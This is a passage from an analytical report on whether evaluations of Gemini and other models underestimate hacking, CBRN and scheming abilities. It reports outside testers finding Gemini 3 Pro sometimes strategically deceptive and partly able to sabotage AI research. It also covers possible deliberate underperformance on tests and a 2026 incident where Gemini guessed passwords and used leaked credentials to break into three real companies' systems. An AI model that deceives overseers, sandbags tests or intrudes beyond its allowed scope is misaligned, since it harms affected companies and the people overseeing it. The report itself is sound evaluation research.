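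The bigger problem is that Palisade used OpenAI's models, not Gemini 1.0. The headline comparison of 95% with 29% therefore fails the fairness test. But Palisade also ran one of its models, GPT-4o, in both a basic and an improved setup on the same 85 tasks:

| Setup for GPT-4o | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic harness | 1 | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| Basic harness | 10 | 43 of 85 (51%) |
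| Improved harness | 5 | 79 of 85 (93%) |

This comparison is fair, and the gain is almost as large as the headline gain. Extra attempts solved 17 more tasks, and the better harness solved another 36 with half as many attempts.

The basic harness followed the benchmark's original design. It allowed ten actions per attempt, showed the model only its last five commands and their results, and cut each result to 500 characters, or about 80 words. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, describes solving capture-the-flag challenges as trial and error, but ten actions leave little room for that. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that agents often found the flag but ran out of actions before submitting it.

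Most of the improvements were simple. The team showed the model its full history, with up to 3,500 characters per result, and installed tools that the model had tried to use. It turned on an OpenAI feature that forces the model's output into a valid format. The model also wrote down its reasoning before each action, as in the ReAct loop. In the final version, each attempt lasted up to 30 turns, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, wrote a plan before the twelfth turn. (The 79 tasks in the table are for a version in which GPT-4o wrote its own plan.)

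To see which parts mattered, the team changed one setting at a time and counted how many of the 81 solved tasks it lost:

| Change to the final agent | Tasks lost |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, instead of GPT-4o for reasoning and actions | 10 |
| No forced output format | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 4 |
| No planning step | 3 |
| No extra software packages | 3 |
| 10-second limit on each command instead of 5 minutes | 3 |
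| GPT-4o instead of o1-preview for planning | 2 |

In the tests, reversing a single change never came close to undoing the improvement. Turtayev and colleagues attribute most of the gain to ReAct, but they never tested the final agent without it or with the earlier short memory. More elaborate methods didn't help. A search that generated five possible actions at each step and kept the two most promising did no better than ReAct with a plan.

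#### How much the newer models explain

The gap between Gemini 1.0 and Palisade's final agent is about 66 percentage points. One way to estimate how much of this comes from the difference in models is to compare OpenAI's models in the basic harness with one attempt per task. GPT-4o solved 31%, GPT-4 47% and o1-preview 58%. If Google DeepMind's harness was about as good as this one, the difference in models accounts for between 1 and 28 points of the gap.

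The final agent used GPT-4o for most of its work, which points to the low end of the range. But GPT-4o scored lower in the basic harness than the older GPT-4, so its 31% probably understates its ability. GPT-4's score implies a difference of 17 points, about a quarter of the gap, which seems a reasonable middle estimate. Elicitation would then explain most of the rest.

Gemini 1.0 might not have scored 80% with Palisade's harness. Palisade didn't test it, and a weaker model may not be able to use better tools.

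Memorized answers may also have helped OpenAI's models. An agent based on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks, so the team suspected that the benchmark had leaked into the training data. When the team told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, the agent got nine right, though seven of those tasks may have been easy. Counting all nine as failures would still leave Palisade with 72 of 85, or 85%. Memorization is also a poor explanation for GPT-4o's improvement, because the model would have known the same answers in the basic harness.

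A more serious weakness is that Palisade improved its agent by studying failures on the same 85 tasks it used for the final score. Some of the fixes, such as a tool for breaking one kind of encryption, may not help much on other tasks. An attacker could tune an agent in the same way by rehearsing on a copy of the target, but not when facing an unfamiliar network.

The pilot's score was probably too low, though nobody can say by how much. The underestimate probably didn't hide a serious danger, because these were high-school exercises and even a perfect score would have been little evidence that the model could attack real networks.

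### Project Naptime

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software, had found an even clearer case six months earlier. This time Meta had reported the low scores, after testing several companies' models on its benchmark CyberSecEval 2. It had concluded that the models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defense.

Meta gave each model the full source code of a small program and asked for an input that would break it. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, running the program or trying again after seeing what happened. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought this made the tasks unrealistically hard, since human experts test and revise their guesses.

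Their system, Project Naptime, let the model take up to 16 steps and gave it tools like those a human researcher would use. The model could look up parts of the code, write Python scripts and run the program in a debugger, which shows what is in memory at each point. A controller then automatically checked whether the model's input worked.

Glazunov and Brand first reran Meta's original prompt on the same models, with the same numbers of attempts as their own system. Their comparison therefore passes the fairness test. Scores run from 0 to 1:

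| Test | Model | Attempts | Original prompt | Naptime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
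| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

(A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. In the memory corruption test, the model has to make the program crash.)

The well-known "20 times" gain compares Meta's published score for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, 0.05, with the 1.00 it reached using Naptime. But Meta's score is for one attempt, and GPT-4 Turbo took more than one to reach 1.00 with Naptime. With ten attempts each, the score rose from 0.12 to 1.00, an eightfold gain. When the starting score is so close to zero, a small change in it also changes the multiple a lot. For Gemini 1.5 Pro with 20 attempts, the same calculation gives a gain of about 50 times.

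The gains on memory corruption were much smaller. Project Zero's headline was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but the 0.24 wasn't GPT-4 Turbo's score, which was 0.16. Part of the rise came from a tool that detects crashes more reliably, which changes the scoring as well as the elicitation. Glazunov and Brand removed an easy, unintended flaw from some of the programs and reran the test. The table shows these corrected results, with the crash detector on for both setups.

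With a single attempt, the Naptime harness lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.27 to 0.22. A model that has to use several tools in sequence has more chances to make a mistake, and the tools helped only when the model had repeated attempts. A tester who tried Naptime with only one attempt could easily have concluded that better tools don't help.

The easiest improvement came from changing the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 on buffer overflows with Naptime and 20 attempts. Meta's prompt had left out that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit one, the score rose to 0.72.

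They also tried bigger budgets for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the uncorrected memory corruption test, where it had scored 0.60 with 20 attempts of 16 steps. Doubling the attempts raised the score to 0.68, while doubling the steps raised it to 0.76. That fits the later research on token budgets, in which runs had to be long enough before extra attempts helped much.

A large company with every reason to test properly can still publish scores that are far too low, and nothing about the mistake was specific to Google or Meta. However, Project Zero concluded that language models still needed substantial progress before they would meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work.

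A sign of such progress came by November 2024. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Willison describes how Project Zero used a system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for the developers to fix it before release. The system looked for variants of known flaws, which is easier than starting from nothing. Still, the model had scored 0.02 on buffer overflows after 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, which gave little reason to expect that it could help find a real flaw.

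### What carries over to Gemini 3 Pro

Improvements to the harness Google used for Gemini 3 Pro would probably produce smaller gains than these. The worst scores in these studies came from setups with obvious handicaps, such as a ban on written reasoning or a memory limited to five commands. Google's harness had few such handicaps because it included forced reasoning steps, retries and extra tools.

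Google's researchers also knew about this work. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), the study behind Google's key skills benchmark, lists Naptime among the more complex systems for measuring the most a model can do. It also lists EnIGMA, a harness that lets a model use interactive programs such as debuggers. Google doesn't mention a debugger or a code browser among Gemini 3 Pro's tools, though if a debugger was installed, the model could run it through the Linux shell.

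Gemini 3 Pro also had little room to improve on the older challenges, because it solved 11 of the 12 hard ones. A better harness would matter most for the 13 whole-attack challenges, none of which the model solved. Palisade's first study and Naptime provide little evidence about these, since both used short tasks. GPT-4o often solved Palisade's tasks in one or two turns.

### Outside teams in hacking competitions

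In March 2025, Palisade tested whether outsiders would get better results from AI models than its own staff did. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two competitions run with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises. Outside teams entered their own AI agents alongside Palisade's, and all competed against human teams.

The first event, AI vs. Humans, had 403 registered teams, 20 challenges, a 48-hour limit and a prize pool of $7,500. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, was an established annual contest with 8,129 human teams and 62 challenges.

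| Agent | Built by | AI vs. Humans: solved (rank) | Cyber Apocalypse: solved (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAI | Outside team | 19 (20th) | 20 (859th) |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | Outside team | 19 (30th) | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Outside team | 19 (33rd) | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Outside team | 18 (34th) | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Outside team | 14 (65th) | Did not enter |
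| ReAct&Plan | Palisade | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 (2,953rd) |

In the first contest, the best outside agent finished sooner than Palisade's Claude Code agent but solved no more challenges. Palisade's agent was an ordinary commercial product with a prompt for solving such challenges. Palisade had set the difficulty using ReAct&Plan, the design behind its 95% on InterCode-CTF, and expected that design to solve about half of the 20 challenges. Four outside agents and the Claude Code agent solved 18 or 19, with four of the five solving 19, so the contest was too easy to separate them.

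In the second contest, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. Petrov and Volkov explain that they hadn't built their harness to work with outside machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. But Palisade's best agent solved at most five of the roughly 21 challenges that didn't need outside machines, so this limitation probably wasn't the only problem.

ReAct&Plan solved only 2 of 62 challenges here after solving 95% of InterCode-CTF. Much of the drop must come from harder tasks and the missing connection, but a harness tuned on one benchmark won't necessarily draw out a model's abilities well on another. Google faces the same risk if it carries a harness over from single-skill challenges to whole attacks.

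More development time didn't reliably lead to a higher score. The CAI team took about 500 hours to build its harness, while the person behind Imperturbable took 17 hours to adapt EnIGMA and Claude Code, and both agents solved 19 challenges in the first contest. Most of Imperturbable's prompt changes were ordinary, such as telling the model to inspect the task before choosing a strategy, not to guess the flag, and to prefer tools it could use more easily.

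All agents in each contest had the same tasks, but Petrov and Volkov don't report which model each agent used. A better model could explain some of CAI's lead. The study is good evidence that one team can miss a fault in its own setup, but weaker evidence of how much elicitation alone improved performance.

Recruitment also depended on luck. Palisade invited nine security startups, but none accepted, and the winning team was a startup it hadn't invited. An open contest brings in people with different ideas, but the organizers can't count on the best people entering.

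### Independent measurements of Gemini

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than testing before release had found. This general warning doesn't show that the same happened with a recent Gemini model.

Outsiders would find it hard to fairly compare their own results with Google's hacking scores, because Google hasn't released the key skills challenges. It has also retired its other hacking tests, saying they add little to what the key skills benchmark already measures. That may well be right, but it leaves outsiders without a common test. But RE-Bench is public, so another group could run Gemini on Google's five tasks with a different scaffold.

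The independent testers use their own tasks and don't cover every model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR has limited capacity and may measure a new model late or skip it. AISI left Gemini out of its long runs on a simulated network. In September 2026, AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains, with earlier OpenAI models for comparison.

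Results on different tasks can't show who tried harder. When METR (2026) revised its task set, its estimated time horizons rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, even though the models hadn't changed. If an outside group rated Gemini 50% higher than Google did on a different set of tasks, the tasks alone could explain the difference.

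In the closest comparison on ordinary skills, Google's own programming score for Gemini 3 Pro was slightly higher than the one obtained with an outside scaffold, which gives no sign that Google tries too little. But companies want high programming scores because they use them to promote their models, while a high score on a dangerous-capability test brings extra work and perhaps a delayed release. Good elicitation in programming therefore doesn't prove equally good elicitation in hacking.

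### The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro

The main evidence that Google's scores were not too low comes from the outside groups Google brought in to test Gemini 3 Pro. Google says these groups chose their own methods, and that it compared their findings with its own before deciding whether the model had reached a CCL. It found no serious disagreement.

For hacking, the outside testers built tasks around situations that would matter in a real operation. Gemini 3 Pro was faster than human testers on some well-defined tasks, such as tool use and basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Google's security team judged these results consistent with its own.

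Other testers looked at whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research while working on it unsupervised. They found it was better at this than earlier Gemini models but didn't consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They concluded it was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe this way on its own, and Google's experts agreed. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testers also reached conclusions close to Google's.

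This agreement deserves significant weight. More attempts in Google's own harness would repeat any fault in it, while an outside group with its own tools and tasks is less likely to share that fault. Google also arranged early access for the testers, which most independent researchers lack. One group reported that the model was sometimes strategically deceptive, so the testers weren't simply approving everything.

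How much weight it deserves depends on how likely the testers were to find an ability that Google had missed. Let q be the chance, before the outside tests, that Google missed a dangerous ability, and s the chance that the outside testers would find it if it existed. If they find nothing, the remaining chance that Google missed something is

q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

Suppose q is 20%. A thorough outside test with an 80% chance of finding the ability would cut the remaining chance to about 5%. A brief test with a 10% chance of finding it would leave about 18%, barely lower than before. (These numbers are only illustrations, and they assume that the testers never report an ability that isn't there.)

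Google gives too little information to tell which of these is closer to the truth. It doesn't say how many people took part, how long they had, which scaffolds they used or how many tokens they were allowed. The only figure it gives for the amount of testing is the number of prompts in the manipulation tests, which measured harmful answers rather than skill. Google DeepMind (2025) names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who tested its models, including Gemini 3, but doesn't say which group did what.

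The testers also worked on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google says the final version was similar and that its regular capability tests showed no material change in ability. Those tests are probably good enough, because a large jump in hacking skill would likely raise programming and reasoning scores too.

"Consistent" is also a loose standard. Almost any model does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so the main hacking result would fit a wide range of abilities. In Google's tests, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges. If the outside testers' hard tasks were about as hard as those, the testers got less out of the model than Google did. If their tasks were closer to the whole-attack challenges, their results would support Google's zero out of 13. Google doesn't give the outside testers' scores or describe their tasks in enough detail to tell.

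The sabotage results fit this pattern less clearly. The outside testers saw an improvement over earlier models, while in Google's own tests of stealth and situational awareness, Gemini 3 Pro performed about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models and often worse. Both results can be right, because sabotaging research also takes research skill, and Gemini 3 Pro had improved on parts of RE-Bench. But an outside test of a specific kind of harm can detect progress that a more abstract test misses.

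On balance, the outside results make a large and easily found error by Google less likely. They do little to rule out an ability that would take weeks of work or a very large token budget to bring out, unless the testers had those resources. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google again used independent testers for CBRN, hacking and manipulation.

### Gemini's break-ins during testing

In September 2026, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test that May. This may be a stronger result than any in Google's reports, because the targets were real.

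Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the AI security company Irregular ran a capture-the-flag exercise in which Gemini had to get information from a fictional company. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one of three cases, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it found login details in a public repository and used them to enter protected systems. It stopped once it realized that the companies were real.

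These incidents don't show that Google's scores were too low. Google hasn't said which Gemini model was involved, so there is no published score to compare them with. Sabin describes the techniques as basic, and a model could carry them out while still failing all of Google's whole-attack challenges. It's also unclear how many runs the three break-ins took.

The incidents are still relevant to how well anyone understands these outside tests. A source told Sabin that the AI labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations of how the tests would run. If developers can be unsure whether a test has internet access, it is harder to trust a summary of an outside test's results.

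### How the comparisons differ

Only the comparisons that keep both the model and the tasks fixed isolate the effect of elicitation:

| Comparison | Same model? | Same tasks? | What changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind's pilot and Turtayev and colleagues | No | Nearly | Model, harness, tools and possibly attempts | 30% to 95% |
| GPT-4o in Palisade's two harnesses | Yes | Yes | Memory, tools, reasoning, planning and turns, with attempts cut from 10 to 5 | 51% to 93% |
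| GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, 20 attempts, by Glazunov and Brand | Yes | Yes | Room to reason, tools and steps | 0.20 to 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro on corrected memory corruption tests, 20 attempts | Yes | Yes | Room to reason, tools and steps | 0.32 to 0.58 |
| Palisade's best agent and CAI in Cyber Apocalypse, by Petrov and Volkov | Not stated | Yes | Harness, developers and possibly model | 5 to 20 of 62 |
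| Google and the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro | Nearly | No | Testers, methods and tasks | No serious disagreement |
| Google's hacking tests and the May 2026 break-ins | Not stated | No | Real targets and accidental internet access | No comparable score |

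## From a test score to a verdict: safety margins and their critics

Google doesn't need perfect elicitation if it leaves enough room for error between a score and a decision. It leaves some room by setting the alert threshold below the CCL, so it looks more closely at a model before the model becomes dangerous. It leaves more when experts judge whether the model has reached the CCL, because they apply a safety margin for what Google calls "the limits of our threat modeling and evaluations". If they can't exclude that it has, Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards to match.

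The label rightly requires experts to have a reason to clear a model, but Google doesn't say how sure they have to be. One expert might use the label for any chance above 1%, and another only for a chance above 30%.

### What the margin has to cover

The "safety buffer" in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) allows for growth in capabilities between tests, but less of it is left for that growth if the tests fail to draw out everything the model can already do.

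Let S be the score the testers got, g the extra points a determined user could get from the same model, and r the rise in ability before the next test. The buffer works only if

S + g + r < CCL

Suppose the CCL corresponds to 80 points, the alert threshold is 60, and models gain 15 points between tests. A model that scores 59 seems safe, since its successor should reach only 74. But if the testers missed 10 points of the model's ability, a determined user could get 84 from that successor before Google tests again.

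By Mary Phuong's round figures for Gemini 1.5, a few weeks of elicitation were worth 3 to 4.5 months of progress between models, which gives a rough idea of how large g can be compared with r. A buffer that allowed for only three months of growth would have left no room for the gain from elicitation.

The buffer also stops helping once a model crosses the alert threshold. Google then relies on its experts' judgment that the model is still below the CCL, as it has for hacking since Gemini 2.5 Pro.

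### Compute-equivalent gain

Elicitation and growth are easier to compare in the same unit. Davidson and colleagues proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), which reviews ways to improve a finished model, such as tools, prompts and scaffolds. A technique's CEG is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. Suppose a search tool raises a model's score from 40% to 50%. If a model trained with five times as much compute scores 50% without the tool, the tool has a CEG of 5.

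Most of the techniques in the review had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. These gains are large compared with the retesting interval in the first version of the FSF, which was a sixfold increase in effective compute.

Suppose a model with effective compute C scores just below the alert threshold, and Google has set the threshold so that a model with 6C would just reach the CCL in the same test. Suppose also that the testers left out a tool with a CEG of 5. With that tool, the current model performs like one with 5C. The remaining margin is 6/5, or 1.2, so a 20% increase in effective compute would bring a model with the tool to the CCL. But Google wouldn't have to retest until effective compute had increased by 500%.

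If the missing tool had a CEG of 20, the current model would already be past the CCL by a factor of about 3.3. To allow for both growth and the missing tool, Google would have needed a margin of 30 (6 × 5) in the first case and 120 (6 × 20) in the second.

The other trigger for retesting, three months of progress in fine-tuning, would help if Google's testers had adopted new techniques in the meantime. But if they repeated the test without the missing tool, they would make the same mistake.

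This example assumes that the gains can be multiplied together, and Google has never published how far its thresholds are from the CCLs in units of compute. The estimates also date from 2023, and developers have since trained models to reason step by step and use tools. Testers now get some of these gains without any effort, and g includes only the gains from techniques they leave out.

AISI's newer results on token budgets suggest that g can still be large. The estimated hacking time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. Assuming for illustration that horizons double every six months, testers with the small budget would notice a given level of ability about 17 months late. Few testers would choose such a small budget for a release decision today, so this delay is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

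### The hacking verdicts

Google's hacking results have risen quickly, and its verdicts have changed more slowly:

| Model | Published result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 0 of 12 hard version 1 challenges | Not capable of whole attacks |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of 12 hard version 1 challenges | Alert threshold met by 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, CCL not reached |
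| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 hard version 1 challenges, 0 of 13 whole attacks | Alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No counts, but better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12 of 12 challenges, against five for the previous generation | CCL not ruled out |

The alert threshold gave an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro met it, as did Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card Google DeepMind published on August 1, 2025. In February 2026, Google still judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the CCL. That is at least six months of notice, provided the verdicts in between were right.

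The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro is the hardest to assess. The model solved 11 of the 12 version 1 challenges, which left almost no room to measure greater capability. Google had expected this and already developed the whole-attack challenges with an outside partner. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of those, and Google wrote that the preliminary results "confirm that Gemini 3 Pro is still below the CCL".

"Confirm" is too strong, even if the elicitation was good. Google believes the danger is that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper through "full or partial automation" of the key skills. Its staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, data theft and spying by states. They worked through each case with one or two experts, who estimated the cost of each of seven phases and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The phases run from reconnaissance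 to whatever the attackers do once they are in control.

A model can therefore be dangerous without completing an attack by itself. Suppose an attack costs $700,000, spread evenly over the seven phases. A model that handles five of them for almost nothing cuts the cost to about $200,000, but it scores zero on a test that counts only complete attacks. The version 1 challenges are closer to Google's theory of partial automation because they measure individual skills. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the hard ones.

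Google's answer is that if the two remaining phases need a rare expert, the attacker still has to find one, so cheaper help with the other five may not lead to many more attacks. The CCL also requires additional expected harm on a severe scale, which cheaper attacks don't necessarily cause. But Google hasn't published its cost estimates or said how large a cost reduction would put a model at the CCL. The zero out of 13 is decent evidence that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't replace a team of hackers, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't make such a team a lot cheaper.

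#### The rise from five to 12

In October 2026, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had solved 12 of 12 challenges and the previous generation had solved five. Both numbers are hard to fit with the earlier results. The five doesn't match Gemini 3 Pro's published score of 11 on the hard version 1 challenges or its published score of zero on whole attacks.

Most likely, the tasks are whole attacks, perhaps with one of the original 13 removed, and the score of five belongs to a later Gemini 3 model such as 3.1 Pro. In that case, Google's models went from zero to five to 12 in less than a year. If Google instead retested Gemini 3 Pro itself, the improvement from zero to five would come from better elicitation or easier tasks, and the reason for clearing the model in November 2025 would look much weaker.

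Some of the rise from five to 12 may also come from a better setup for Argon rather than from the model. Gemini 3 Pro had a better setup than the Gemini 2.5 models.

This hardly matters for the decision about Argon, because more effort couldn't raise the score of a model that solves everything. Google then reached the cautious verdict. How the five came about does matter for the older verdicts, and for estimating how soon the tests will become too easy for the next model.

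### The CBRN verdicts

Google became less concerned about CBRN risk while its models improved. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in 2025, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Google later ruled this out in a single sentence, saying that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Gemini 3 Pro then did not reach the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as Deep Think or better on the multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't seem to have had less knowledge. But Google had changed the standard. It says the updated FSF is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" because its assessments now focus on the harm a model would add, whereas earlier ones mostly measured capability in isolation.

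That is a sensible change, since a model can know a lot of biology without making an attack more likely. But Google changed the standard and the model at the same time, and it didn't judge Deep Think by the new standard or Gemini 3 Pro by the old one. Readers therefore can't tell how much each change affected the result, or whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the alarm under the old standard.

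Google described the information from Gemini 3 Pro as accurate and "occasionally actionable". Three months later, Google DeepMind described the information from Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in Deep Think mode, as "highly accurate and actionable". Both models stayed below the alert threshold because their answers still weren't novel, or complete and detailed enough, to give attackers the help that the CCL requires. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google added that the missing instructions were for "critical stages".

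The wording suggests that the model had moved closer to the threshold, but it's impossible to say how much closer. It also makes the verdict depend more on whether answers are complete, which is what elicitation can most easily improve. A tester who gets an incomplete answer can ask about the missing step, try another phrasing, or combine parts of several answers, but it's harder to draw out novelty this way.

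Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon separately against the CCL and the new, lower TCL, with about five pages on the CCL and one on the TCL. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this extra level as good practice, because Google now has to deal with a risk before it becomes severe. The extra level could also make elicitation errors less serious, since a model that scores somewhat too low for the CCL may still reach the TCL. The hacking domain has no TCL, although Google's models have been closest to a CCL there for longest.

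### Stealth and situational awareness

Google's scores have risen fastest in its tests of stealth and situational awareness. Gemini 3 Pro solved 4 of the 15 challenges in November 2025, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 14 less than a year later.

Google's argument from these tests is that a model can't cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions inside the company unless it can both understand its own situation and hide what it is doing as well as the best humans could. Google called the approach exploratory and didn't tie it to explicit criteria for accepting risk, but it relied on the same reasoning when it assessed the strategic deception that outside testers had found in Gemini 3 Pro.

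Gemini 3 Pro often did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on one stealth challenge, "Oversight Pattern", it did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models in general. The number of attempts doesn't explain the drop, because both Pro models had 50. Google took the results as evidence that Gemini 3 Pro lacked the skills it would need. But a generally stronger model is unlikely to have lost an ability that its predecessor had. It seems at least as likely that Gemini 3 Pro had the ability and approached the task differently, or that the scaffold suited it less well.

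Gemini 3.1 Pro had already shown progress in February 2026, mastering "Max Tokens" and two other situational awareness challenges. It did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro on stealth and stayed below the alert threshold. Google tested it in Deep Think mode, so extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement. The later rise to 14 of 15 is too large to attribute to chance, but the scores alone can't show how much of it comes from a better setup.

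Google can no longer use this set of tests to argue that its newest model is unable to scheme effectively. It has to argue from something else, such as how the model tends to behave or how closely people and software watch it. In the Argon report, Google adds a broader assessment of loss-of-control risk, about 11 pages long, with three pages on key assumptions.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

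Google DeepMind's researchers first set out the argument about stealth in 2025, in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six people worked on the review about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, though the company clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

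The safety case makes two claims. The first is that a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's test scores show it lacks at least one of these capabilities. Elicitation affects only the second claim, and the reviewers found problems with both claims.

They rated the evidence by asking how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The second claim had weak support partly because Google DeepMind had no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed. The situational awareness tests were also narrow and the stealth tests overlapped, so there was less independent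 evidence than you would expect from the number of tests.

A third problem, about elicitation, is that the safety case doesn't make clear whether the "model" is only the language model or also includes scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. Nobody can therefore check whether the test setup was as good as the one Google's staff would use. A model with weeks of notes about how its overseers behave could be much stealthier than one that starts every test with no notes.

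The reviewers disputed the first part with historical examples. The safety case assumes that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers pointed to two incidents that took no skill at hiding. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes because of a bad software release.

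The CrowdStrike example counts against the assumption as written. Knight Capital is less convincing, because its losses were below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe harm. Both were also accidents. Very few software changes do this much damage, so a saboteur would have to find one that does and still passes review. That takes some stealth, but the examples cast doubt on whether it takes as much as the best humans have. If it takes less, a model could be dangerous while scoring below Google's bar, even if the tests fully drew out its abilities.

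The review is also limited because Barrett and colleagues held the safety case to the standard for a decision to deploy a system, while noting that it may have been only a research exercise. They praised the safety case's clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, and wrote that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They wanted evidence about how the company develops and oversees its models as well as test scores, because they thought tests alone can't justify deploying a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

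The reviewers also point out that Google is trying to build some of the abilities that would undermine the safety case, since a useful agent has to understand its surroundings. They therefore wanted the safety case to specify what observed behavior would invalidate it. That seems a fair request, given that Gemini 4 Argon scored 14 out of 15.

### Scores without a stated threshold

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, made a broader criticism of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI Companies' Eval Reports Mostly Don't Support Their Claims* (2025). The essay mainly argues that the companies' models often appear to do well on tests of dangerous capabilities, yet the companies call them safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies fail to draw out their models' full capabilities and share too little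 for outsiders to judge how far the tests fall short.

The two complaints are connected. If a company said that a model would reach the CCL by completing eight of 13 whole attacks, readers could ask whether better elicitation might raise a model's score from zero to eight. When the company gives only the score, they can't tell whether an error of two challenges would matter.

In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a document on its safety tests, and experts said this broke promises the company had made to governments. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the accusation was "inaccurate" and that a fuller technical report would follow. When Google published a six-page model card, an AI governance expert called its safety information "meager".

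The July 2025 comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) was more favorable to Google. It rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical tests as moderately detailed and Anthropic's as highly detailed. Meta's account of its hacking tests for Llama 4 had minimal detail and no numbers. The comparison measures how much companies disclose, so a company could rank well by fully describing weak tests.

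Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, published that November, addresses some of the criticism. It defines each CCL next to the verdict, describes the setup of the agent tests and gives exact counts for hacking. Google also says it used the outside tests to look for weaknesses in its assessment process, and that the tests "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach".

Stein-Perlman's main point still applies. Google doesn't say what RE-Bench average would meet the alert threshold, how large an effect on people's beliefs would count as dangerous manipulation, or how many whole attacks a model would have to complete to reach the hacking CCL. Its experts may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but they could still write down in advance which results would change their minds, and publish that with the verdict. This would also protect Google from the suspicion that it moves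 its thresholds when a model gets close to them.

### Whether early safeguards make up for weak elicitation

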